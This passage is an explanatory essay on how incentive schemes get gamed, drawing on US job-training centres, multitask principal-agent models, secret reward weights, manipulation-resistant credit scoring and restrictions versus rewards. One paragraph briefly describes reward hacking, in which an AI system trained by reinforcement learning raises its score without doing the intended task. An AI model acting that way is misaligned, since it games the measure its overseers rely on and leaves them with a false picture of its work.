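# Changing the rewards or changing the rules when an incentive scheme is gamed

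## What gaming is and what a designer can change in response

An incentive scheme ties a reward, such as pay, a larger budget or public recognition, to a measure of what a person or an organisation does. Employers, governments and insurers use such schemes because they can rarely watch the work, and because the result they want is often slow or expensive to observe. The reward gives people a reason to raise the measure, and some ways of raising it do nothing for the designer's purpose. Economists call the use of such methods gaming. It occurs in hospitals, schools, sales offices and the training of AI systems, and a designer who discovers it has to decide what, if anything, to change.

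### The job-training centres

In 1982 the US Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act, under which more than 620 local centres trained people who were poor or had trouble finding work. The Act aimed to give trainees lasting skills that would raise their earnings and reduce their reliance on welfare. Nobody could observe that effect directly, because it means comparing a trainee's earnings with what the same person would have earned without training. An experimental evaluation at just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million (Courty and Marschke, 2003, in *Making Government Accountable*). The Department of Labor settled for an immediate measure, the share of a centre's trainees who had a job on the day the centre took them off its books. Centres that beat their standard for the year could win extra funding. In 1987 the average award was about 7 per cent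 of a centre's budget (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011, in *The Performance of Performance Standards*).

The scheme's weak point was the date on which a trainee counted as finished. Training had no natural last day, and the Department wanted caseworkers to have some freedom in choosing one. Under the previous programme, centres had kept some trainees enrolled for two or three years after the last contact, apparently to avoid recording them as failures. The new programme therefore required centres to close the case of anyone who had received no services for 90 days.

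Centres then chose when to close each case within the 90 days. If a trainee had a job at the end of training, the centre, on average, closed the case that day. Otherwise, it kept the case open until the trainee started a job or, if none came, until the last day allowed. This timing got no trainee a job, but Heckman and colleagues report that it raised the measured employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent.

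Centres could also choose how many jobless trainees' cases to close at the end of the accounting year, when each held a stock of trainees who had finished, had no job and had not yet used up their 90 days. Suppose the standard is 60 per cent, and a centre has closed 200 cases, 130 of them with jobs, for a rate of 65 per cent. It has 40 jobless trainees in stock. If it closes all 40 cases, its rate falls to 130 out of 240, or 54 per cent, and it loses the award. It can close 16 and still meet the standard, carrying the other 24 into the next year. In general, a centre with *E* trainees in work out of *N* closed cases, facing a standard *S*, can close up to *E*/*S* − *N* more jobless cases and still meet the standard. A centre far above the standard can close its whole stock, and a centre with no hope of an award gains by doing the same, because it then starts the next year without those cases.

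The centres' records fit this pattern. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) examined whether the timing was only bookkeeping and concluded that it harmed the programme's real goal. The centres that manipulated dates most produced the smallest gains in trainees' earnings. That alone could mean that weak centres were more willing to manipulate dates, but centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the accounting year, which is harder to explain that way.

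In 1990 the Department switched to measuring trainees' jobs and earnings over the three months after their cases closed. In a telephone survey by Courty and Marschke, nine of the eleven administrators who answered the question said that staff had begun tracking trainees through those three months. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing, and some pressed employers to keep people on until the thirteenth week. After that week, all contact stopped. The survey was small and people answered from memory, but the cut-off at week 13 suggests that the measure influenced centres' behaviour, since a centre that cared only about lasting employment would have had no reason to stop there. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 extended the period to six months and added a comparison of earnings before and after training. This comparison is flawed because people tend to enter training just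 after their earnings have dipped, and those earnings would probably have recovered somewhat anyway.

Courty and Marschke (2007), in the journal version of *Making Government Accountable*, describe a feedback loop in which the Department sets a measure, local managers learn to game it, and the Department discovers the gaming and revises the measure. They do not claim that gaming explains every revision.

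Economists would call the Department the *principal*, the party that sets a scheme, and the centres *agents*, the parties whose behaviour the scheme is meant to steer. The employment rate was the *performance measure*, the observable quantity on which the *reward* (here the extra budget) depends. *Gaming* means raising the measure, or the reward it brings, in ways that do not serve the principal's purpose. In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems, a program scores a system's attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts the system towards whatever scored higher. The score serves as the reward, and a system can sometimes raise it without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

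### Three forms of gaming, and two things that resemble it

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, list three forms:

- Agents move effort from valuable work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure. When Chicago began to hold its schools to account for reading and mathematics scores, teachers gave less attention to science and social studies.
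- Agents exploit the rules of classification, so that performance looks better without being better. Some American law schools created make-work jobs for their own graduates, who then counted as employed in a magazine's rankings.
- Agents distort the timing of what they do or report. Company managers whose bonuses depend on annual income shift income from one accounting year to another.

The job-training centres did all three to some degree, though timing was their speciality.

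A centre that waited until day 40 and then reported a real job on its real date was gaming the scheme, not committing fraud, because it told no lie and broke no rule. If it had invented the job, the Department could have audited and penalised it under existing rules. The Department can't punish gaming until somebody rewrites the rules. Teachers who tamper with their pupils' answer sheets are committing fraud, and the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for them by searching for classes that combined unexpected jumps in test scores with suspicious patterns of answers.

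Honest effort on a poor target is harder to separate from gaming. In the early years the Department also rewarded centres for a low cost per trainee placed in work. A caseworker who took that at face value would have avoided long classroom courses and put people into the first available job, sincerely believing that the Department wanted this. The management scholar Steven Kerr gave the classic account of such cases in a 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of his examples was the university that hopes for good teaching but rewards research, so a professor who neglects lectures to write papers is doing what the university rewards. Separating honest effort from gaming matters because a principal can partly correct honest effort by explaining what it wants, but an explanation does little to change the behaviour of an agent who already knows and prefers the award.

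Showing gaming also takes more evidence than showing that people respond to a reward. Critics of the job-training programme accused centres of cream-skimming, or enrolling applicants who would have done well anyway. Heckman and colleagues point out that a preference for job-ready applicants does not prove gaming by itself, since those applicants might also gain the most from training. Critics would have to show that they gain less. This is one reason so much of the solid research concerns dates and thresholds, where only the award explains an agent's choices.

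Some of these economists use the word "gaming" only for actions that raise the measure and also waste resources or do harm. They use "accounting manipulation" for actions that raise the measure without doing either. The distinction affects the remedy. If every centre inflated its employment rate by the same eleven points without waste or harm, the Department could simply subtract eleven points, but a subtraction would not restore the training lost in June.

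Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people use it as a target. The job-training data offer some support for it. Heckman and colleagues describe a test that compared how closely the three-month measures tracked the programme's real goal before and after the Department began to reward them, and the link appeared to weaken. If that holds generally, a designer cannot vet a measure in advance by checking that it goes along with good results. A high employment rate may well indicate a good centre before it is rewarded, but afterwards it may reflect the centre's skill at choosing dates that improve its figures.

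### What the designer can change

The designer can change the reward. The *reward rate* is what one more unit of the measure earns, and the *reward schedule* is how this rate varies with the level of the measure, for example through quotas, thresholds and caps. In most states a job-training centre got nothing below its standard, and this threshold gave centres a reason to manage their stock of jobless trainees at the end of the year. If the Department had paid a fixed sum for each trainee in work, a centre would have gained nothing by holding back jobless trainees in June, but it would still have gained as much by waiting up to 90 days for a trainee to find a job.

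Rates can also steer agents towards people they would otherwise avoid. Courty, Kim and Marschke, in *Curbing Creamskimming*, studied changes in what centres stood to gain from enrolling members of particular groups. Caseworkers enrolled more people from the groups whose value to the centre rose, including weaker candidates, but they could still pick and choose within each group. (Economists have a formal theory of the mismatch between a measure and real value, which they call distortion, and it limits what any change of rate can achieve.)

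A designer may abolish a reward, as the Department did in 1990 with the one for low costs, arguing that it discouraged longer training. Centres then offered more vocational classes, but gains in earnings fell because those classes raised earnings less than the other main kinds of training did. The reward had been discouraging centres from offering an expensive and rather ineffective service.

A designer can keep the reward but change how performance is measured, by lengthening the period of measurement, adding measures, or replacing one that agents have learned to exploit. In *Learning to Game the System*, Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020) study when to replace a measure, using a theoretical model in which a new measure makes the agent's knowledge of the old one useless. If agents learn mainly by cutting corners and seeing what goes unnoticed, the designer may do best to replace measures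 at random times, before any gaming appears, so that experimenting is not worth the risk. If agents would learn the weaknesses anyway by doing the job, it can be better to keep a measure for a fixed time, tolerate some gaming towards the end, and then replace it. Li and colleagues think the Department of Labor was in the second situation, which makes its slowness look less like negligence.

A designer can also conceal part of the scheme. Courty and Marschke suggest that the Department could have checked trainees' employment on a random date within a long window, so that centres would have had no particular week to prepare for. Ederer and colleagues analyse a scheme in which the agent knows both measures but not which will carry more weight, and therefore spreads its effort to be safe. The drawback is that the principal has to pay people who dislike risk more to accept uncertain pay. In their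 model, secrecy is worth the extra pay only when agents know something the principal does not, dislike risk enough to hedge, and do work in which balance across tasks is important.

A *rule change* alters what agents may do, who measures them, or how choices turn into outcomes, rather than what they earn. The simplest kind is a *restriction*, a rule that forbids an activity or limits its amount. The 90-day limit, for example, left the award unchanged and stopped centres from keeping inactive trainees enrolled for years, but it also gave centres a new limit to work up to.

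A *gate* is a condition that an agent must meet before any reward is due or some action becomes available. Under the 1998 Act, states at first had to reach 80 per cent of their agreed level on every measure, and an average of 100 per cent within each programme area, before they could apply for an incentive grant of $750,000 or more. A state could make up for a poor result on one measure with a good one on another, but only if the poor result was at least 80 per cent of the agreed level.

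The principal can also measure results without relying on the agent's own records. States now have to calculate results from unemployment-insurance wage records, as Heckman and colleagues note, and a training centre has much less influence over those than over its own case files. Finally, the principal can change the procedure. The 1998 Act gave some trainees a form of voucher to spend with a certified provider of their choice. Previously, the local programme had contracted with providers on their behalf. Congress meant this to widen choice, and gaming may have had little to do with it, but it also shifted a decision from the agent to the trainee, whose interests differ.

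The remaining option is to leave the scheme alone if it still does more good than harm. *Gaming and Effort in Performance Pay*, a working paper on kidney dialysis in the United States, describes mixed effects from a scheme in which Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled Americans, ties payments to clinics' quality scores. Patients who would have lowered a clinic's score were between 14.3 and 71.5 per cent more likely to move to another clinic, often in circumstances suggesting that they had not chosen to go. Under certain conditions, the scheme also led clinics to provide better care. Deciding whether to keep it requires weighing the better care against the harm to patients who had to leave, not just counting gaming incidents.

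Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied employment programmes whose contracts moved from partial to full payment by results. They found that providers engaged in cream-skimming and other gaming, with little effect on the programmes' outcomes. Full payment by results seemed to raise the number of job placements among the more employable clients, though the jobs did not last longer. A government that abolished such contracts because providers gamed them would stop the gaming but might lose the extra placements. What people do under a gamed scheme should be compared with what they would do under the next best arrangement, which will have its own supervision costs and probably its own gaming.

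## Why adjusting the size of a reward has a limit

A principal who discovers gaming can pay less for the measure, or pay more if real work seems to be suffering. Both responses change only the reward rate. A short calculation gives the best rate and the share of the possible benefit it can achieve. That share depends on how distorted the measure is.

### The best rate

Suppose an agent can put effort into several activities. Let *a* list the amount of effort put into each activity, *v* the value to the principal of one unit of each, and *p* the amount by which one unit of each raises the measure. The total value is then *v*·*a* = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + …, and the measure is *p*·*a*. Effort costs the agent ½|*a*|², half the sum of the squared amounts, so each further unit of an activity costs more than the last. The agent receives a salary plus *b* for each unit of the measure.

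One more unit of the first activity adds *bp*₁ to the agent's pay and takes *a*₁ in effort. The agent therefore does more of each activity until the extra pay equals the extra effort, which gives *a* = *bp*. The values in *v* do not affect this choice.

The principal wants the largest surplus, meaning the value created minus the agent's cost of effort. Pay drops out of the sum because it only moves money between the two parties. The cost of effort stays in, including effort spent on gaming, because the salary has to be high enough to keep the agent in the job. With *a* = *bp*, the surplus is

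*b*(*v*·*p*) − ½*b*²|*p*|².

The first term grows in proportion to the rate and the second with its square, so if *v*·*p* is positive, the surplus rises at first and then falls. It peaks at the rate *b* = *v*·*p*/|*p*|², where it equals (*v*·*p*)²/(2|*p*|²).

A principal who could dictate every activity would choose *a* = *v*, the point at which one more unit of anything costs exactly what it is worth. The surplus would then be ½|*v*|², the most that anyone could attain. Dividing the first surplus by the second gives

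(*v*·*p*)²/(|*v*|²|*p*|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between *v* and *p*, pictured as two arrows. If the arrows point the same way, the best rate reaches the whole attainable surplus. At an angle of 30 degrees it reaches 75 per cent, at 60 degrees 25 per cent, and at a right angle nothing.

Raising the rate moves the agent further along the line on which *p* lies, but never off it, so even the best rate can only bring the agent to the point on that line nearest to *v*. In this model, quotas, thresholds and caps do no better, because the same mix of activities takes the least effort whatever level of the measure the agent aims for.

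### An example with three activities

For example, an employer might pay a technician for each repair ticket closed. The technician can repair machines, take extra care so they don't fail again, or split one job into several tickets, which the rules allow. Each unit of repair or care is worth 1 to the employer and splitting is worth nothing, so *v* = (1, 1, 0). Each unit of repair or splitting adds 1 to the ticket count and care adds nothing, so *p* = (1, 0, 1).

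An employer who knows that a repair is worth 1 might offer a rate of 1. The technician would then do one unit of repairs and one of splitting. The repairs create a value of 1, but the two activities cost ½ each in effort, so no surplus remains. The best rate is ½, which produces half a unit of each activity, a value of ½ and a cost of ¼. The surplus of ¼ is 25 per cent of the attainable surplus of 1. Every rate above 1 leaves the two parties worse off than no reward.

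The employer can do better by changing something other than the rate:

| What the employer does | Best rate | Repairs, care, splitting | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for tickets only | 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 25% |
| Forbids splitting | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 50% |
| Measures care as well, but allows splitting | 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 67% |
| Forbids splitting and measures care as well | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 100% |

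Forbidding ticket splitting doubles the best rate, because the employer no longer has to keep the reward low to discourage it. The table assumes that the ban and the extra measurement cost nothing and work perfectly, so both look better than they would in practice. If the employer can count split tickets separately, deducting 1 for each has the same effect as the ban. The deduction changes the reward, but it depends on a second measure that detects the gaming.

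Now suppose each split ticket does as much harm as a repair does good, perhaps because the technician makes unnecessary visits to the customer. Then *v* = (1, 1, −1), so *v*·*p* and the best rate are both zero. The good and harm produced by a small reward would cancel out, and the technician's effort would be wasted. If the employer could forbid splitting, a rate of 1 would again be best.

### Distortion and risk

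The calculation follows work by the economist George Baker, who published his model in 1992. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) describe an earlier version in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In that version, the agent's circumstances change, and the principal pays on an imperfect measure of the agent's real contribution. The agent works hard when effort raises the measure, which may not be when effort is most useful, so the principal offers a weaker reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that effort in each circumstance can count as a separate activity, which turns Baker's problem into one about lists of activities like *a*. Neither version depends on the agent disliking risk.

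Ten years later Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterised performance measures by the two properties in his title. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow him in using the angle θ for distortion, and they assume the same cost of effort as above. In the notation used here, their best rate for a single period is

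*v*·*p*/(|*p*|² + *r*σ²),

where *r* is the strength of the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the chance events that affect the measure. When either is zero, this is the rate already derived. Otherwise the best rate is lower, because the principal has to compensate the agent for uncertain pay, and the share of the attainable surplus falls to cos²θ multiplied by |*p*|²/(|*p*|² + *r*σ²). If *r*σ² is 2 in the technician's case, the best rate drops from ½ to ¼ and the share from 25 to 12.5 per cent. More accurate counting of tickets could win back the second loss. It would do nothing about the first, which is why a very precise measure may still deserve only a small reward.

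Kaarbøe and Olsen give a reason why cutting the reward rate may not stop gaming. A school that pays teachers nothing for test scores may still treat good scores as a sign of talent when it sets later salaries or assigns classes, so its teachers still have a reason to teach to the test.

### When unmeasured work competes for attention

The technician in the example never takes extra care, whatever the rate, so the reward cannot make care any worse. Real employees often do some unrewarded work willingly, and a reward for something else can draw them away from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom built their model around this possibility. Their leading case is a teacher who can teach basic skills, which tests measure, or higher-order thinking, which they assume nobody can measure. If the teacher does some of both, the best rate on the measured task is

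α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

- *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task and on the unmeasured one.
- *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are the speeds at which further effort on each task becomes more costly as the agent does more of it.
- *C*₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for time and negative when one makes the other easier.
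- *r* is again the agent's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the variance of the error in measuring the first task.

The fraction *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The numerator of the formula is the value of the measured work minus the value of what it displaces, and the denominator is the correction for risk. If there is no risk and *B*₁, *B*₂, *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ all equal 1, the best rate is 1 when the tasks do not affect each other (*C*₁₂ = 0), ½ when they compete moderately (*C*₁₂ = ½), and 1½ when they help each other to the same degree (*C*₁₂ = −½). Whether to pay teachers for test results therefore depends partly on whether drilling basic skills leaves less time for thinking skills or makes them easier to teach.

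If the unmeasured work is valuable enough, the formula gives a negative rate, which amounts to a fine for good test results. A teacher who could lower the results without effort would easily escape such a fine, so the best practical rate is zero, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. (Holmstrom and Milgrom also use the model to work out when a principal should exclude competing activities instead of paying more for the favoured one.)

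Their Proposition 1 describes a case in which any reward at all is a mistake. A homeowner hires a contractor and cares about two things. The first is attention to detail, courtesy and helpful advice, which nobody can measure. The second is finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure and reward. Both are valuable, but without any of the first the job is worth nothing. An hour costs the contractor the same whichever way it goes, and the contractor is content to work up to a certain total number of hours without extra pay. The proof compares three possible contracts:

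1. If the homeowner pays a fixed price, the contractor works the contented number of hours and does not mind how to divide them. The homeowner can ask for the most valuable division, and the contractor has no reason to refuse.
2. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, every hour moved from detail to speed earns money and costs nothing extra. The contractor moves them all, and the job becomes worthless.
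3. If the homeowner penalises punctuality, the contractor spends no time on it and works fewer hours in total. The homeowner could have had a better result by paying a fixed price and asking for all the contented hours to go into detail.

The fixed price is better in each comparison, even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk. But the comparisons rest on strong assumptions. A contractor who depends on recommendations would not abandon courtesy for a tiny bonus, and the sudden collapse in the second case comes from assuming that hours are perfectly interchangeable. If they are less interchangeable, the earlier formula applies, and the best reward may be small instead of zero.

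Holmstrom and Milgrom use the proposition to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do reward it, and they suggest this is because commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check quality. A rival explanation they mention is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make a completion date meaningless.

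### Evidence on unrewarded quality

Field studies give the theory only partial support. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, cite three in which workers on piece rates, a fixed sum for each unit produced, did work of about the same quality as workers on flat wages, and two in which workers gave up quality for quantity. Researchers can compare quality only if somebody has recorded it, and a manager with the same records can punish bad work, which may explain part of the disagreement. In one of the three studies that found no loss of quality, the workers knew the firm would fine them for poor workmanship.

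Al-Ubaydli and colleagues therefore set up a job where they could measure quality precisely but workers could not be sure that they could. They hired temporary staff through an employment agency to pack fundraising letters for a charity for two days, without telling them that the job was an experiment. They randomly assigned each worker either a flat wage of $9 an hour or $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. Workers had to match letters with address labels, put in the right enclosures and then check each address against a long list. Monitors collected the envelopes every hour but left the paperwork on the address checks until the end of the day, which suggested that they would monitor the checks less closely.

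Workers on the piece rate packed no more envelopes and made no more mistakes than workers on the flat wage, although the multitask model predicts more of both. The 35 workers on the flat wage packed about 14 envelopes an hour and the 31 on the piece rate about 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the address checks, the piece-rate workers made 0.20 errors per envelope and the flat-wage workers made 0.49. The piece-rate workers also made fewer of the worst errors, such as sending a letter to the wrong household, but the evidence for that difference weakened once the researchers adjusted for the day of work and the workers' characteristics.

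Al-Ubaydli and colleagues propose that workers judge from the contract how well their employer can monitor them. An employer who pays by the envelope must be able to count envelopes, and a new worker may assume the employer can also detect mistakes. A simpler possibility is that the piece-rate workers were grateful to earn about $10.60 an hour. The researchers tested both ideas with a laboratory experiment and another field experiment, and concluded that beliefs about monitoring explained the results better.

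The sample was small, and two days is too short for workers to learn how closely an employer really checks. In one of the two studies that did find a loss of quality, the workers had been in the job long enough to know. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model probably describes experienced employees better than newcomers, and a piece rate that improves quality in its first week may not keep doing so.

### Hiding which task will earn the reward

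Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test. The scheme of Ederer and colleagues rests on the same idea, since agents do not know which of two measures will carry more weight.

In Ederer and colleagues' model, an agent has two measurable tasks and privately knows which one is easier. The principal wants a reasonable amount of both. If the principal openly pays the same rate for each, the agent does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would restore the balance, but the principal does not know which task that is. Offering two contracts and letting agents choose does not help either. The contract meant for agents who find the first task hard pays well for that task, so it appeals most to agents who find the task easy, and they take it and do only that task. Ederer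 and colleagues prove that no set of openly announced linear contracts, in which pay rises in proportion to each measure, can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

If the principal tosses a coin to decide which task will earn the higher rate, and hides the result from the agent until the work is over, an agent who dislikes risk enough will hedge by doing some of the harder task. Suppose the harder task takes 25 per cent more effort per unit and the principal will pay for only one task, at a rate of 1. The formulas of Ederer and colleagues show that an agent whose dislike of risk (*r* in the earlier formulas) is 4 does 0.23 units of the easier task and 0.17 of the harder. If *r* is 1, the amounts are 0.32 and 0.10. If *r* is below about 0.5, the agent does only the easier task and gambles that the coin will favour it.

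Ederer and colleagues identify three situations in which the coin toss beats every open linear scheme, provided that the principal cares enough about balance:

- The agent only slightly prefers one task to the other.
- The agent dislikes risk strongly and the measures contain little random error.
- The random errors in the two measures are very small or nearly always move together.

In each of these cases, the principal does almost as well as if it knew which task the agent found easier. A principal who does know should not toss a coin, because openly paying more for the harder task gives the same balance without the risk. The comparison also covers only linear contracts. A more complicated open contract could match the coin toss at lower cost, but Ederer and colleagues argue that it would be hard to describe and hard for agents to understand.

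Keeping reward rates secret can balance effort only between tasks that the principal already measures. The technician's employer could not use secrecy to get more care, because the employer doesn't measure care. If splitting jobs raised both measures, the technician would gain from splitting them however the coin toss set the rates.

### Putting less weight on data that are easy to manipulate

Lenders, search engines and colleges use measures mainly to sort people or websites, and those being sorted may change their behaviour to get a better result. The weight a lender puts on a piece of data works like a reward rate, because it determines how much a borrower gains by improving that data. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how large the weight should be if the rule's designer only wants accurate decisions.

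In the model, people differ in their natural level of the data, which is what the designer wants to know, and in their gaming ability. The designer cannot see either one. The observed figure is the natural level plus an amount of manipulation that grows with both gaming ability and the weight *b*. Because abilities differ, a high figure may come from a person with a high natural level or from a skilled manipulator, and a larger weight makes the two harder to tell apart.

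Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which natural level and gaming ability vary equally and independently. If the designer corrects for the average amount of manipulation, the average squared error of the decisions is (1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴. The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences, and the second is the error from treating manipulation as real.

If a naive designer estimates the weight from data collected before anyone had a reason to manipulate it, the estimate is 1. The error is then also 1, the same as if the designer had ignored the data. A designer who keeps collecting new data and re-estimating eventually settles at a weight of 0.68, with an error of about 0.32. The best weight, 0.59, still leaves an error of about 0.29.

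The re-estimating designer stops lowering the weight too early because each estimate treats people's behaviour as given. A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the existing data, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm, and it improves the data by reducing manipulation. In this example, most of the gain comes from taking account of manipulation at all, and this last reduction in the weight cuts the error by only about 9 per cent. Frankel and Kartik show that the last reduction can help much more in other cases.

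The best weight is hard to maintain. Once people have adjusted to 0.59, the weight estimated from fresh data is 0.74, so the designer has to keep 0.59 even though 0.74 looks better. A single bank may be unable to do this, because competitors that use the same credit data more fully would gain an advantage over it. The conclusion can also reverse if the designer values the ability to manipulate. A college might want students who are good at preparing for tests, since they may also prepare well for its courses.

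With one kind of data, the designer can choose only the overall weight. With many kinds, it can shift weight from behaviour that is easy to fake to behaviour that is hard to fake, which changes the direction of *p* as well as its length. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tried this in Kenya, where lenders use records of people's phone use to decide how much they can borrow. Borrowers there have learned to respond, and in a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan.

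Björkegren and colleagues built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones. They first offered participants money, at random, to change particular habits, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts in a given week. The responses showed how hard each habit was to change. People could alter outgoing communications more easily than incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. Simple quantities, such as the average length of a call, were easier to shift than complex ones, such as how much the length varied. The researchers then built these estimates of difficulty into the statistical method that turns phone use into a prediction, so that it relied less on habits that people could easily change.

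In the second stage, the researchers offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were, for instance, high earners or intelligent. Only some participants received details of the rule the app used. Disclosure reduced predictive performance by 23 per cent on average for rules built by standard methods, but by about 8 per cent for rules that allowed for manipulation.

A lender could instead keep its rule secret and re-estimate it from time to time, as many firms do. In the researchers' simulations, repeated re-estimation sometimes improved predictions only slowly and sometimes never settled. Secrecy also fails once borrowers work out the rule, and a regulator may demand that the lender explain the rule.

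The Kenyan experiment imitated lending without making loans, and its participants had little time to share tricks. Commercial borrowers have more time and more to gain, so a lender would probably have to remeasure how hard each behaviour is to fake as people found easier methods. The approach also needs some informative behaviour that is hard to fake, because moving weight among habits that are all easy to change will improve the predictions very little.

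## When a restriction works better than a reward

A principal who can measure little of what matters gains little by adjusting reward rates, but can still limit what else the agent does. A restriction removes activities that compete with the main job, so the principal has less need to make that job attractive with rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore treat restrictions as substitutes for rewards and expect employers to use them most where performance is hard to assess.

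### Private business in working hours

In one model, an agent divides time between a main job and activities that benefit only the agent, such as making personal phone calls or selling another firm's products. The employer can forbid an activity but can't limit the time spent on it. Many offices work this way, because it is easier for a supervisor to notice a personal call than to check that calls take up less than 2 per cent of the week.

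Suppose an hour of the main job is worth *p* to the employer and earns the agent a commission of *b*. If *t* hours of a private activity are worth *v*(*t*) to the agent, an agent who is free to pursue it continues until another hour would be worth only *b*, which is where *v*′(*t*) = *b*. The agent's total hours depend only on the commission, so all the time spent on the activity comes out of the main job. The agent's private gain matters to the employer because an agent with more freedom will accept a lower salary. The employer should therefore compare *v*(*t*) with *pt*, the value of the same time in the main job.

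This comparison gives the rule in Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 3. The employer should allow an activity only if its average return, *v*(*t*)/*t*, exceeds *p* at the number of hours the agent would choose.

For example, suppose an hour of the main job is worth 1 and *t* hours of the private activity are worth 1.5*t* − *t*²/2. At a commission of 0.8, the agent stops the activity when 1.5 − *t* = 0.8, after 0.7 hours. The average return is 1.15 an hour, so the employer should allow the activity. At a commission of 0.2, the agent stops after 1.3 hours and the average return falls to 0.85, so the employer should forbid it. The table adds the assumption that the agent works 7 + *b* hours in all.

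| Commission | Hours on the activity | Average return | Total value if the employer allows it | Total value if the employer forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.15 | 7.905 | 7.800 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 7.005 | 7.200 |

The decision switches at a commission of 0.5, when the agent would spend exactly one hour on the activity.

An employer can be right to forbid a valuable activity. Suppose the agent would also like to phone home, which is worth 1.2 an hour for the first half-hour and nothing after that. The original activity is worth more than the call at any length up to two hours. But the agent hangs up after half an hour at either commission, so the call's average return is always 1.2 and the employer should allow it. The employer has to worry about activities that the agent would spend too long on.

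### Why stronger pay and greater freedom go together

Proposition 4 gives the best commission:

*b* = *p*/(1 + *r*σ²/*m*).

Here *r* is again the agent's dislike of risk and σ² the variance of the error in measuring the main job. The new term, *m*, is the extra time the agent puts into the main job for each unit of extra commission. In the example, *m* is 1 under a ban, because the agent can respond only by working longer. It is 2 if the employer allows the private activity, because the agent also cuts back on that activity.

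If *r*σ² is 0.5, the best contract sets a commission of 0.8 and allows the activity. If *r*σ² is 4, because the main job is much harder to measure, the best contract sets a commission of 0.2 and forbids it. The best contract changes abruptly when *r*σ² reaches about 1.46. At that point the employer should ban the activity and cut the commission from 0.58 to 0.41 at the same time.

Pay and freedom rise together because each makes the other more useful. A high commission keeps private activities short, which makes them worth allowing. An agent also responds more strongly to a commission when it has private activities to give up. If the employer could measure the main job perfectly, it could pay the full value of the work and leave the agent free to do anything. In the example, the agent would then spend half an hour on the private activity, which is the amount the employer would choose.

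Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why a salesperson on commission may have more freedom during the day than a clerk on a fixed wage. They also predict that people who work from home will depend more on performance pay. On their account, a bureaucracy's rigid rules are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure and reward.

In the technician's case in the previous section, by contrast, a ban on splitting repair tickets allowed the employer to pay a higher rate. A stronger reward encourages splitting, because it raises the measure, but discourages private business, because it takes time away from the measured job. Cutting a commission to reduce ticket splitting may therefore lead the technician to spend more of the day on private business.

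Some evidence comes from Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's studies of the electronic components industry, cited by Holmstrom and Milgrom. Firms there used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was the difficulty of measuring each person's sales. One explanation is that a firm can more easily stop its own employees from selling other manufacturers' products. Another, from Holmstrom and Milgrom, is that an employer who owns the customers' goodwill can avoid paying high commissions that would lead staff to neglect that goodwill. The evidence fits both explanations, so it supports the link between poor measurement and employment more strongly than the value of the restriction itself.

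An employer can also change who does which task. In another model, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should make only one person responsible for each task, and put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another. The employer can then strongly reward performance in the first job without drawing that worker away from hard-to-measure tasks. A school could do this only if different teachers could teach basic skills and higher-order thinking separately.

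### Setting a price or fixing an amount

A restriction can also set an amount instead of forbidding something outright. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked when a regulator should fix the amount of a good and when it should set a price and let the producer choose the amount. With complete information, the regulator could get the same result either way. The choice matters when the regulator is uncertain about the producer's costs. Weitzman's approximate formula for the advantage of a price is

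Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″)/(2*C*″²).

- Δ is the expected surplus under the best price minus the expected surplus under the best fixed amount. A positive figure favours the price.
- σ² is now the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit.
- *B*″ is the change in the benefit of one more unit as the amount rises. It is negative, because each further unit is worth less than the last.
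- *C*″ is the change in marginal cost as the amount rises. It is positive, because each further unit costs more.

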